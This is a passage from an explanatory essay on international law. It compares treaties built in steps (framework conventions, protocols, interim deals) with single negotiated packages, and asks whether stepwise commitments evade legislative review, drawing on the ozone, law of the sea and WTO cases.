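# Treaties Made in Steps or as One Package, and Whether the Steps Escape Review

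## Steps, packages and who reviews them

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. States that want to make a large commitment, such as free trade in most goods or the end of a class of weapons, can put all of it into one treaty or build it up from smaller agreements over years. A *step* is one agreement or decision in a series that makes up the larger commitment. A *package* is a set of commitments that states negotiate together and accept or refuse as a whole.

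Whether a treaty is made in steps or as one package affects what diplomats can get other governments to sign. It also matters to legislatures, courts and voters, who may want to refuse. *Review* means examination of a commitment by someone able to refuse or change it. Critics of the step-by-step route say that a series of modest agreements can lead a state to a commitment its reviewers would have refused if it had been presented all at once. Defenders reply that every step gives reviewers another chance to stop. Proposals for international limits on the computing power used to train AI now raise the same dispute.

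### The life of a treaty

Before negotiations begin, somebody has to decide what they will cover and who will take part. This decision, called the mandate, often comes from an existing international organisation. States fight over it because adding or removing issues and parties changes what each participant can hope to gain, as Gehring (2007) explains in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*. Developing countries, for instance, wanted the UN General Assembly rather than the UN's environment programme to launch the climate talks, to keep climate close to economic development. The mandate can also come in stages. When several governments hesitated to negotiate a tobacco treaty, the World Health Organization's assembly first set up a working group to list what such a treaty might contain. Burci (2020), in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, calls this phase unusual. Governments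 hold the power to refuse at this point, since they can oppose the mandate or stay away.

Delegates mostly negotiate by consensus, which means that a text passes when nobody objects. Any state can therefore block a text by objecting, but Gehring notes that silence counts as agreement, and that a settled point is hard to reopen because those who were indifferent have already adjusted to it. The delegates then adopt the finished text. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules for other treaties, adoption takes the consent of every state that helped draw up the text or, at an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting. A state that is outvoted loses little, because adoption alone does not bind any state to the treaty.

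Signature comes next. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign; anyone else needs a document of authority. For most treaties among many states, signing shows that the government intends to go further but creates no positive duties. Until the signatory makes clear that it will not join, however, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) says that signature alone binds in some treaties, mostly those between two states. The state then has no later chance under international law to refuse, so any review at home has to happen before it signs.

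When a treaty must be ratified after it is signed, the gap between the two steps is meant to allow review. It gives a government time to seek approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty requires, generally without a deadline. Legislatures can refuse the treaty during this period, and in some countries courts or voters can too. Which of them has a say depends on the constitution and the kind of agreement. For example, the United States has routes that avoid the two-thirds Senate vote, and some European Union treaties need ratification by every member state while others do not.

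*Ratification* is the act by which a state binds itself to a treaty, normally by depositing a signed document with whoever keeps the treaty. People also use the word for the legislature's vote, but that vote alone does not bind the state internationally, and a government can win it and still decline to ratify. If a government ratifies without the approval its own law requires, the state can escape the treaty on that ground only if the breach was "manifest" and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A legislature bypassed in this way may have a remedy under domestic law but can seldom count on one under international law.

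Ratification brings a treaty into force only once the conditions its negotiators chose are met. The 1967 refugee protocol needed six accessions, and the International Criminal Court needed sixty ratifications. The 1996 nuclear test ban needs ratification by every state on a list. A state that stays out of the Court refuses only for itself, but a listed state that does not ratify the test ban holds it up for everybody. Some treaties also allow *provisional application*, which puts the treaty into effect before ratification is complete. A state can normally end this by notifying the others that it does not intend to join.

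By default, a treaty amendment does not bind a party that declines to accept it, and the United Nations handbook describes a fresh ratification or acceptance as the normal requirement. But a treaty can set a different rule. Under some treaties, an amendment binds every party once enough of them have accepted it. Under others, it takes effect after a set period if no party objects. The power to refuse an amendment may therefore lie with each state's legislature, with a minority of parties large enough to block it, or with an official who must send an objection before the deadline.

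A state's last chance to refuse a treaty is to withdraw from it. Many treaties set terms for withdrawal. If a treaty doesn't, a party can leave only with the consent of all the parties, or on twelve months' notice if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Under the Vienna Convention, a party can also withdraw only from the whole treaty, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. This affects the choice between steps and a package, because a state that took on its duties in five separate treaties can leave one and keep the other four, but would usually have to give up all of them if they were in a single treaty.

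### Binding and non-binding agreements

All of this concerns agreements with legal force. Governments also make political commitments, in declarations, accords and codes of conduct, which create no duty under international law and need no ratification. A document is a treaty if the parties plainly intended to bind themselves in law, whatever its title, so an exchange of letters can be one. The UN's treaty office, which keeps a public register of treaties, applies that test and does not register what its handbook calls "mere political commitments".

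People also use "binding" more loosely. Bodansky and Diringer (2010), in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, separate an agreement's legal form from three other things people may mean: whether the wording is mandatory ("shall") or hopeful ("should"), how precise the duties are, and whether anyone checks compliance. The 1992 climate convention is a treaty, yet it gave developed countries only an aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels. Conversely, Bodansky and Diringer credit a General Assembly measure without legal force with a large reduction in driftnet fishing on the high seas.

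Legal form still matters in their account, because breaking a treaty damages a state's reputation more than breaking a non-binding commitment, and some national courts will enforce treaties. But legal form seems a poor guide to how much review a step deserves. A voluntary scheme can also become law. Under voluntary guidelines, states first asked exporters of hazardous chemicals to get the importing country's consent, then made the procedure a treaty duty in 1998. Legislatures asked to approve such a treaty are judging a practice already in use.

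### From package to step

A world trade round is the clearest example of a package. The World Trade Organization's *The Doha Round in brief* describes nearly every item of the talks as part of "a whole and indivisible package", under the rule "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". The opposite extreme is a series of separate treaties, each ratified on its own, with no promise of another. Most agreements fall between these two extremes.

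A *framework convention* is a treaty that sets aims, general duties and institutions, and leaves specific duties to later treaties called *protocols*. By that definition it is close to a treaty made in steps, but for a legislature the tobacco convention was much like a package. Burci calls it "a mixed instrument", in which a few articles wait for later elaboration but most contain duties that governments can carry out at once, such as those on packaging, advertising and smoking in public places. By January 2020 it had 181 parties and only one protocol. It also forbids reservations, the statements by which a joining state excludes or modifies particular provisions for itself. During the talks, countries including the United States objected that without reservations they could not in practice get the convention through their parliaments.

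Governments can also carry out a package gradually. The US Congress approved the end of import quotas on textiles in December 1994, as part of the law that put a whole trade round into effect, according to the International Trade Administration's *WTO Agreement on Textiles and Clothing (ATC)* (2022). The quotas then ended over ten years, in four steps by the WTO's count. These steps carried out a decision that Congress had already seen in full. The Doha package was otherwise indivisible, but its mandate, which Third World Network quotes, allowed agreements reached early to take effect before the rest.

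Negotiators can deliberately design a treaty that falls between a series of steps and a single package. A state normally cannot ratify only part of a treaty, but the treaty may allow it. For example, the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons requires each joining state to accept at least two of its protocols. For any of these designs, it is useful to ask how much of the eventual commitment a reviewer can see while refusal is still possible.

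### Four meanings of "escaping review"

The criticism that steps escape review combines four complaints, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. Suppose a fishing country's parliament would refuse outright to give up two-fifths of the country's fleet.

*No review* means that nobody except the negotiators can refuse the step. For example, delegates to a fisheries treaty's annual meeting might cut the catch limit by a fifth, and the new limit would bind every party the next morning. Defenders of such a rule will answer that parliament approved the annual meetings when it approved the treaty. That is a fair answer if the treaty caps what the delegates may do, because parliament then knew the worst case when it voted. Without a cap, parliament reviewed the delegates' power without knowing how they would use it.

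*Weaker review* means that a step goes to a less powerful body, or needs a smaller majority, than the whole deal would. For example, a government whose treaties need two-thirds of the senate might put half of a fishing deal into an agreement that needs only a simple majority. If the whole deal would have won two-thirds anyway, the government has saved itself some trouble but evaded very little review.

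An *unreviewed total* is the subtlest of the four, because every step gets a full and proper vote. For example, parliament might approve a cut of one-tenth in the remaining fleet five years running, but never vote on the total cut of 41 percent. Whether this is an escape from review depends on what the members knew. If they had read the final target in the first treaty, they can hardly say the total surprised them.

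*Late review* means that the vote comes when the treaty has become harder to refuse. For example, parliament votes on the fisheries treaty two years after the government began applying it and paid owners to scrap their boats. The members are still legally free to refuse, but doing so would cause more disruption than it would have at the start. Packages are open to this complaint too. The trade round that created the WTO took seven years, and a legislature that disliked one chapter of the result had to weigh it against everything else in the deal.

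Lawyers can look for missing or weaker review by reading constitutions and treaty texts. Showing that the total went unreviewed, or that review came late, is harder because it requires evidence of what legislators noticed and what they would have lost by refusing.

### The views in dispute

Supporters of building treaties gradually point out that states seldom agree at the outset on how bad a problem is. Bodansky and Diringer add that small agreements allow trial and error, that scientific knowledge changes, and that states come to trust an institution only after watching it work. *From public health to international law*, on possible tobacco protocols, states the method's premise that dividing obligations into "smaller, more manageable pieces" advances the overall goal. Bodansky and Diringer support the method cautiously. They warn that some regimes stall or go backwards and that gradual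 building may be too slow to prevent catastrophic climate change, and they recommend it only as the most promising course that politics then allowed. Gehring cites a harsher critic, Lawrence Susskind, who called the convention-and-protocol method "fundamentally flawed".

One argument for settling everything together is that if governments agree on the easy items first, the countries that wanted the hard ones have nothing left to trade. *Towards a more balanced approach to WTO negotiations* traces the trade package to this worry, since its designers wanted to stop talks from advancing only in areas that interested some countries and not others. A package also helps with review, because a legislature voting on it can compare everything the country gives up with everything it gains. The obvious drawback is delay. Gehring, with the UN law of the sea negotiations in mind, warns that linking many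 separate issues in one enormous package makes talks cumbersome and creates a significant risk of failure.

Some of the best support for the suspicion that steps evade consent comes from people who favor steps. Gehring writes that a framework convention "generates permanent pressure on reluctant member states to reconsider their positions", and that states deliberately alter the later bargaining in this way. Gehring presents this as a way to get environmental law made, but a voter who would have rejected the end result would object to this pressure. Whether the objection holds depends largely on how the pressure works. Nobody has evaded consent if new evidence persuades a reluctant government, but review comes late if the evidence stays the same and only the embarrassment of standing alone grows.

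The opposite view is that making a treaty in steps requires states to consent more than once. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, points out that protocols remain subject to the ordinary law of treaties and so are not in themselves any easier to negotiate. When a protocol needs ratification, each state can examine it afresh, and has no obligations under it if it stays out. In January 2020 the tobacco protocol had 58 parties, and 123 parties to the convention had not joined it. Some of those were probably just slow, since the protocol had been in force for little more than a year, but joining the convention had not bound any of them to the protocol. This argument is persuasive for steps that need a new ratification, but it is much weaker where a treaty lets a meeting of the parties change the numbers for everyone, because a legislature may then get no second vote.

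## How negotiators divide a commitment into steps

Negotiators who cannot get a whole commitment at once can start with part of it and plan to add the rest later. *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, by Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester, describes three ways to do this, taken from earlier work by Abbott and Duncan Snidal. Many states can join a binding treaty that contains few real duties, many states can accept real duties that have no legal force, or a few states can bind themselves to real duties before others join.

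Negotiators can also postpone part of the decision. Under an interim agreement, states hold the situation still while they negotiate lasting terms. They can also adopt a treaty with one disputed annex unwritten. (Some governments split treaties by legal competence, meaning who has the power to approve which part, but that is mainly a way to change the reviewer.)

| Technique | What states settle first | What they leave for later | What usually starts the next step |
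|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention, then protocols | Aims, general duties, institutions | Specific limits and dates | New evidence, or a review date in the treaty |
| Interim agreement, then final agreement | A temporary freeze and some reward for it | The lasting terms | The interim agreement's expiry date |
| Treaty first, annex later | The main text | One disputed or technical part | A deadline for the annex |
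| Voluntary code, then binding treaty | The content of the rules | Legal force | Experience with the code |
| Narrow start, then widening | Duties for a few states or on a few subjects | Other states and subjects | Good results, which attract new members |

### What a framework convention contains

Lawyers have no standard definition of a framework convention, and no two such conventions are identical, as Smith (2020) notes in *A Framework Convention for the Protection of the Environment*. But Matz-Lück finds that they share three elements: a statement of objectives, broad commitments for the parties, and a general system of governance, which in practice means standing bodies that keep meeting once the treaty is in force.

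The objective sets a purpose that later negotiators don't have to argue about again. In the 1992 climate convention, for example, it is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate. The commitments are usually loose, such as a duty to take "appropriate measures", although Abbott and colleagues note that duties on research and reporting can be quite elaborate. The standing bodies are normally a secretariat and a conference of the parties, where all member governments meet regularly.

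These bodies probably do the most to bring about later steps. Abbott and colleagues expect them to make further rules faster and cheaper than ordinary treaty-making would. Matz-Lück's view is that protocols are no easier to negotiate than other treaties. Both can be right, because a standing conference saves governments from having to find a forum and agree on who attends, but it doesn't make them want the same thing.

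A framework convention can also include a provision that prompts the next step. The climate convention required its parties to review at their first conference whether their commitments were adequate. Bodansky and Diringer recount that at this conference, in 1995, the parties opened the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol's binding emission targets in 1997. Until parties take a further step like this, a framework convention has, as Abbott and colleagues concede, "little effect on behavior in the short term".

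Negotiators who already agree on some specific duties can put them in the convention itself and leave the rest for later. The tobacco convention was a hybrid of this kind, and so is the 1989 Basel Convention on shipments of hazardous waste between countries. From the start, it required exporters to notify the importing country and obtain its consent. In 1995 the parties adopted an amendment to ban exports of hazardous waste from richer countries to the other parties. In 1999 they adopted a protocol on who pays when a shipment causes damage, which the convention had left open. A legislature that reviews a hybrid has some specific duties to accept or refuse, rather than mostly a process for agreeing on duties later, as in a pure framework convention.

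### The ozone layer, 1985 to 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are industrial chemicals once common in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them as spray-can propellants in 1978, and the European Community adopted a voluntary limit on production a year later, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. In 1981 the UN's environment programme, UNEP, set up a group to draft a framework convention.

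The division into two treaties was partly an accident. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) records that in May 1984 UNEP's governing council told the drafters to complete the convention as far as possible and to keep working on a possible CFC protocol. Both were on the agenda when governments met in Vienna in March 1985, but the drafters had finished only the convention, so the conference adopted it without the protocol.

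The result is a nearly pure framework convention. The Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) requires the parties to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, cooperate in research and exchange information. They must also adopt policies to control harmful activities, but only "should it be found" that these activities damage the layer or are likely to. The convention sets no limit on any chemical. It creates a conference of the parties that can adopt protocols if members have the draft six months beforehand. In UNEP's *Declarations made at the time of adoption of the Final Act* (1985), sixteen delegations regretted that the convention had no compulsory way to settle disputes.

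The conference made the next step public in an attached resolution, printed in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985), that asked for further talks on a CFC protocol and a workshop on future production and the costs of controls. The resolution also authorised a conference to adopt the protocol "if possible in 1987" and urged states to control their emissions in the meantime. A legislator who read both the convention and the resolution would have known which chemicals would be controlled next and roughly when, but not how deep the cuts would be.

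Several things changed over the next two years. In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported measurements that revealed the ozone hole. CFC production had begun to grow again by several percent a year, and *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Hammitt, 2009) describes the spray-can bans of the 1970s as inadequate. American industry also changed sides. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) explains that the chemical company DuPont and the industry's main lobby group came to support international limits during the talks, because they expected stricter rules at home anyway and wanted foreign competitors to face the same costs. Companies developing substitutes also stood to sell more of them abroad.

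DeSombre stresses that the negotiators of 1987 still had no clear evidence that human activity was destroying the ozone layer. Measurements of the ozone hole over Antarctica made the risk harder to dismiss but did not prove its cause. The change in industry's position may have contributed as much to the result.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Its original text, in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), limits each party's consumption of groups of ozone-depleting chemicals and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. To calculate its consumption of a group, a party multiplies the quantity of each chemical by that chemical's power to deplete ozone and adds up the results. A country can therefore cut whichever CFCs it finds easiest to replace.

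The parties had to limit their consumption of the main CFCs to its 1986 level from mid-1989, to 80 percent of that level from July 1993, and to 50 percent from July 1998. A freeze on halons, a related group of chemicals, was to follow about three years after the protocol took effect. Developing countries that used little of these substances could delay compliance by ten years. Every party also had to stop importing the chemicals from states outside the protocol, which gave those states a reason to join.

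The parties could cancel the last cut, the halving, by a two-thirds vote if the states in the majority also accounted for two-thirds of the parties' consumption. An earlier UNEP draft would have let states with half of global consumption cancel it, and negotiators had yet to choose between eight and ten years for the deadline. The final text made the halving harder to stop but still gave governments a chance to re-examine the evidence before it took effect.

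The Montreal Protocol took effect on 1 January 1989. Governments had adopted it a year before the Vienna Convention entered into force on 22 September 1988, so they finished negotiating the second step before the first was law. Any legislature that considered the convention after the protocol's adoption could read the specific limits too. The protocol's preamble also names elimination of the chemicals as the "ultimate objective", which weakens the complaint that nobody could see the full commitment in advance. The parties later agreed to a full phase-out, partly through adjustments that needed no new ratification, and in 2016 they extended the protocol to another family of gases in the Kigali Amendment.

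DeSombre argues that governments could not have negotiated all of this in 1985 or even in 1987. That seems right, since in 1985 they could not agree on CFCs alone. DeSombre also warns against treating ozone as typical, because the scientific doubts were easier to resolve than in comparable problems, the chemicals were few and man-made, and some of the companies that sold them could profit from the replacements.

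### Monitoring before limits

European governments had used the same method on acid rain. In the 1960s the Nordic countries complained about pollution blowing over from the United Kingdom, and they spent years looking for a place to negotiate. They tried the Council of Europe and then the OECD, a group of industrialised economies. They succeeded only in the UN Economic Commission for Europe, where, Gehring explains, the subject became part of East-West relations and the United States and Canada also took part.

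The convention of November 1979 provided for monitoring and scientific research but contained no agreed emission cuts, because governments still disagreed about how serious acid rain was. Bodansky and Diringer credit the monitoring and research with reducing the uncertainty and helping to persuade states to act. Protocols on particular pollutants followed, including sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds. In 1999 the parties covered several pollutants in one protocol, which brought part of the series closer to a package.

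A government that agrees to monitor pollution helps to produce the evidence its neighbours will later use to demand cuts. Because monitoring looks harmless, a legislature might approve it with little debate. Legislators ought to know about this effect when they vote, even though they can still refuse the later protocols.

### An interim deal with Iran

Starting with monitoring suits a problem that develops slowly. When one side could change the situation during the talks, negotiators may want to prevent that before they settle anything else. Iran, for example, could have kept expanding its nuclear programme while diplomats negotiated its limits.

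In November 2013 Iran and six powers (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia and China) agreed on a renewable six-month Joint Plan of Action. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5 percent, began to dilute or convert its more highly enriched stock, and gave inspectors more access. In return it got limited sanctions relief and some of its frozen oil revenue. The parties left the lasting limits, their duration and the end of the main sanctions for a final agreement.

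The negotiators missed their first deadlines and extended the interim deal more than once. They reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015. It capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 percent for fifteen years, among other limits, in exchange for much wider sanctions relief. By then, the US Congress had given itself a period to review the final deal.

For the final stage, the 2013 text applied the rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, so the second step was itself a package. Signing the interim deal did not oblige anyone to accept the final one, but a government that walked away in 2015 risked losing a freeze that had held for over a year. The trust created during the interim period helped the negotiators, but it didn't win over the deal's opponents in Washington, and the United States withdrew in 2018.

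### A pandemic treaty without its annex

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO, but left one of its central parts for later, an annex on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits. The annex is meant to have countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them.

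Governments have still not finished the annex, and in May 2026 they agreed to extend the talks by up to a year. *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (Boursorama, 2026) reported that the working group's ninth meeting ended on 13 November with progress on both halves of the bargain but no final text. Three more sessions will follow between January and March 2027. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that the target is now the assembly of May 2027.

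The remaining disputes are substantive. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 delegates were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases would take part, and what a government must do when it detects such a pathogen. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

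The delay has not harmed domestic review so far. Countries cannot sign and ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to a WHO statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026), so no parliament will have to approve the main text without seeing the bargain over vaccines. However, the delay also keeps the parts everyone has already accepted from taking effect.

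The Montreal Protocol used the same technique with a different effect. It gave the parties three years after entry into force to draw up an annex of products containing CFCs. Parties that had not objected to the annex then had to ban imports of the listed products from states outside the protocol. Legislatures that ratified early had to approve this duty before the list existed. Deferring an annex can weaken review considerably when the treaty goes ahead without it, but has little effect on review when the treaty has to wait for the annex.

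### Starting without legal force, or without most of the world

Governments may be willing to try a rule before they let it bind them. The Basel Convention's consent procedure and the one for hazardous chemicals both began in voluntary guidelines. Ministers from around the North Sea issued declarations on pollution that created only political commitments, and governments then based legal rules on them. Bodansky and Diringer think such declarations can start domestic debate and lead to national measures even before a treaty exists.

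They also observe that states take negotiations more seriously when the outcome will be binding, which is a reason to worry about a voluntary first step. If ministries read a voluntary code less carefully, its wording may become the starting draft of a treaty before anyone has examined it closely. States could still vote against ratification later, but by then the text would be harder to change.

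States can write rules before they decide on the legal form. In November 2026 the parties to the convention on certain conventional weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The experts who draft it will also recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the agreement a "significant achievement". The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had just backed negotiations. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

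A small group can skip most of this because it only has to satisfy its own members. The Antarctic Treaty began with a few states that did research in Antarctica. They demilitarised the continent and put their territorial claims on hold, and took up environmental protection and tourism later. The European Union started in the 1950s with a handful of members and a narrower, economic agenda. The Montreal Protocol itself began fairly small. Gehring counts only 25 states and the European Community as immediate signatories, though they included most of the major polluters. By September 1999 the protocol had 170 parties.

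A treaty's founding members review and approve each addition as it comes, but states that join later review the accumulated commitment much more like a package. DeSombre notes that a state ratifying the Montreal Protocol also takes on every amendment already in force.

The European human rights system widened in another way. Governments could join the 1950 convention without accepting its court's jurisdiction or letting individuals bring complaints. States accepted these commitments one at a time, until every member had accepted both. Each acceptance was a separate decision about a court whose record the government could inspect.

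### Reasons to wait, and what waiting costs

Negotiators most often work in steps because they lack knowledge. Abbott and colleagues list uncertainty about whether a problem exists, how severe it is, when it will appear, which remedies work, and how the costs and benefits will be distributed among countries. A state facing such uncertainty cannot tell whether a specific duty is in its interest. It may find out through research and reporting, which is why many first steps consist of little else.

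Trust usually takes longer to build. The European Court of Human Rights did not exist until eight years after the 1950 convention, and it took another ten years to find its first violation. By 1970 it had issued nine judgments. Bodansky and Diringer put its output in 2010 at more than 1,500 decisions a year and attribute much of the growth to governments gradually becoming familiar with the court. Few governments would have accepted so active a court at the start.

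The more modest argument for steps is that they allow trial and error. This only helps if someone examines the results and the rule can still be dropped.

Abbott and colleagues give another reason for proceeding in steps, one that critics of the method could quote against it. Governments may hesitate to give up national control for fear of "alienating public opinion or empowering domestic opponents", and gradual measures avoid upsetting settled expectations quickly. Review is meant to serve those opponents, among others. The same article also argues that information from early steps lets interest groups support or oppose later ones, so that countries can make informed and democratic decisions. Whether the steps avoid domestic opposition or help people make informed decisions depends on whether anyone in the country is paying attention.

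The main objection to all five techniques is that they only postpone the hard questions. When Abbott and colleagues proposed a framework convention for nanotechnology, Brent Blackwelder replied that the risks left no time to negotiate one and that governments should impose a moratorium first. David Rejeski liked the idea but doubted that governments would act without some dramatic event. These objections are serious for a fast-moving technology, because a first step of only research and reporting restrains nobody while the research goes on.

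Postponement worked for ozone because, in the meantime, scientists measured the loss and companies found that they could gain from limits. It is less promising when governments already understand the problem and disagree about who should pay. For example, more laboratory work will not settle how many vaccines a country should get in return for a virus sample.

Waiting can also make a disagreement worse. The 1992 climate convention divided countries into developed and developing groups with different duties. It allowed the division to change over time, for instance as countries grew richer, but according to Bodansky and Diringer, the division became entrenched. By 2005 some developed countries would not accept new binding targets unless the United States and the large emerging economies accepted parallel commitments, and by 2010 the talks on a second round had stalled. Bodansky and Diringer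 suggest that the Kyoto Protocol may have gone too far too soon, before trust had time to develop. But the entrenched division is at least as good evidence for the objectors' view, because by 2010 the countries without limits had been exempt for eighteen years and wanted to stay exempt.

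## What packages and steps each achieve in bargaining

By 2010, the countries without climate limits had little reason to accept any for their own sake. When a government gains nothing on the subject under discussion, negotiators can offer it something on another subject. This exchange, called *issue linkage*, is a package's main advantage over separate agreements.

### Why two bad deals can make a good one

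Suppose countries X and Y are discussing two issues. From an agreement on issue A, X would gain 5 and Y would lose 3. From an agreement on issue B, Y would gain 5 and X would lose 3.

| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Issue A alone | +5 | −3 |
| Issue B alone | −3 | +5 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

Country Y refuses A on its own and country X refuses B on its own, but both accept the pair. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, compare this to ordinary gains from trade, since each country gives way on the issue it cares about less. Combining the issues works only if the countries' priorities differ. If A and B each left Y worse off by 3, the pair would leave it worse off by 6, and Y would still refuse.

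Timing also matters, because if the countries settle A first, X has its gain of 5 and no reason to accept a loss of 3 on B. Y expects this, so it refuses A. The rule that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed solves this problem during the talks, because X's gain on A stays provisional until B is settled.

Linkage can also help enforce a deal after it is signed. In an example from Koremenos and colleagues, the United States might give in to domestic pressure for a tariff on European wine if it didn't expect Europe to retaliate against American beef. They also point out that the countries with the most patents moved intellectual property into the WTO because it had better means of enforcement than the UN organisation that already handled it.

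Koremenos and colleagues argue that governments don't link every issue to every other because each added issue makes bargaining harder, increases the chance that someone will hold up the deal to get more, and puts all the linked issues at risk if one fails.

The hold-up problem arises in this example if the package also needs the consent of a third country, Z, which would gain 1 from it. X and Y would lose 4 between them if Z refused. Z can therefore demand a large part of that 4 in return for signing, even though it would gain from the deal as it stands. When a country blocks a package, the other governments often can't tell whether its objection is sincere.

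Packages can also include items that do more harm than good. If the package also includes an issue C, from which X gains 1 and Y loses 1.5, X gains 3 from the whole deal and Y gains 0.5. Both still prefer it to no deal, though they would gain more in total without C. If X insists on C, Y has to choose between a small gain and no deal.

### The law of the sea

Governments have tried both methods on the oceans. In 1958 a UN conference adopted four separate treaties, on coastal waters, the high seas, the continental shelf and marine life. States could choose which treaties to join, and Bodansky and Diringer note that each ended up with a different membership. States did not agree on how far a country's coastal waters extended, and a second conference in 1960 also failed to settle the question.

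The third conference opened in 1973, aiming to put everything in one treaty. Some issues had to be settled together, since deciding who controlled a stretch of sea also meant deciding who could fish there. Others were linked through bargaining. The naval powers wanted their ships, submarines and aircraft to pass freely through straits that wider coastal waters would put under national control. Coastal states wanted the fish and oil up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Many developing countries wanted a share of the wealth from mining the deep seabed, which the conference treated as the common heritage of mankind.

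The final text gave something to each group. Coastal waters extend twelve miles, ships and aircraft have a right of passage through straits, coastal states control resources out to 200 miles, and an international authority governs mining beyond national limits. Separate treaties probably could not have done this, because a coastal state had no reason to grant passage through its strait in a treaty that dealt only with straits.

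The delegates worked by consensus until nearly the end. In 1981 a new American administration reopened the mining rules, which most delegations had thought were close to settled, and in April 1982 it asked for a vote. The conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions and the United States among the four opposed.

The Law of the Sea Convention does not permit reservations, so the United States could not join for the navigation rules and opt out of the mining rules. Instead, it stayed outside the convention and announced in 1983 that it would treat the navigation rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. This is a weakness of packages, at least when a powerful state can enjoy the parts it likes without joining.

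In 1994 governments largely rewrote the mining rules in a separate agreement to meet the industrialised countries' objections. Most of those countries then joined, but the United States still did not. The package had settled questions that two earlier conferences could not. However, it entered into force twenty-one years after the conference opened, and the developing countries lost much of what they had bargained for on mining.

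### The Uruguay Round

World trade rules also moved from separate agreements to a package. According to Bodansky and Diringer, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began as a provisional record of tariff cuts among 23 countries. In the 1970s its members added side agreements on matters such as subsidies and government purchasing, and each country could choose which to join. The Uruguay Round (1986 to 1993) brought most of these into a single deal and created the WTO.

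Trade negotiators call a package deal a *single undertaking*. The term covers two rules. Governments must agree on everything together, and a country that wants to be a member must accept nearly all of the agreements. A negotiation can have one rule without the other. For example, governments could bargain over five treaties together and still let each country ratify only three.

In the Uruguay Round's central exchange, developing countries accepted rules on patents and services, while rich countries promised to end textile quotas and bring farm trade under common rules. A dispute over agriculture nearly ended the whole negotiation. In Brussels in December 1990, several Latin American delegations stopped negotiating on other subjects because the European Community would not offer deeper cuts in farm support. The talks recovered only after the Americans and Europeans settled most of their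 farm dispute in 1992.

Better enforcement was part of the bargain. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, point out that a country that lost a trade dispute could veto the ruling under the old rules, while under the new ones a ruling stands unless every member rejects it. They believe governments would not have accepted the deeper trade commitments without this change.

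The package also worked by leaving countries worse off if they refused it. The United States and the European Community planned to leave the old GATT when they joined the WTO, so a country that turned down the package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. In the earlier example, if Y would lose 4 by staying out, it would accept a package that made it lose 2. A country's signature on a single undertaking therefore shows that it preferred the package to being left out, but not that it gained compared with the world before the talks.

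### The Doha Round and the power to hold out

WTO members began the Doha Round in November 2001 and meant to finish by January 2005. They came close in July 2008. Pascal Lamy, then head of the WTO, said that positions had converged on 18 of that meeting's 20 topics. The talks broke down on the nineteenth, which was how much farm imports had to surge before a developing country could raise its tariffs. The dispute was mainly between India and the United States. Because the round was a single undertaking, their disagreement also blocked a deal on the other eighteen topics.

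The method succeeded in 1993 but failed in 2008 for several reasons. By 2008, the WTO had more members, and China, India and Brazil were strong enough to refuse. Rich countries had already cut most of their industrial tariffs, so they had less to offer. Perhaps most importantly, nobody could make refusal as damaging as the Americans and Europeans had, because a country that rejected the Doha package would keep all its existing WTO rights.

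In December 2013 WTO members reached a separate agreement on one of the easier subjects, simpler customs procedures. But the step still needed consensus, and in July 2014 India blocked the text until it got firmer assurances about its public food stocks, a different subject. India lifted its objection that November, after reaching an understanding with the United States, and the customs agreement took effect in 2017.

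After a package is split into steps, any member can still hold out by linking a step to another issue if each step needs everyone's consent. Splitting did limit the damage, since India's refusal delayed one agreement rather than twenty.

### Why small steps need less trust

In a package, countries trade concessions on different issues. Steps help when each side fears the other will take its concession and give nothing back.

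Suppose two rivals each have to give up 10 units of something, such as missiles. Each unit given up makes its owner 1 worse off and the other side 2 better off. If both give up everything, each ends up 10 better off. But if one side disarms all at once and the other cheats, the honest side ends up 10 worse off and the cheat 20 better off. Neither wants to go first, and even a promise to act on the same day is risky if nobody can check until afterwards whether it was kept.

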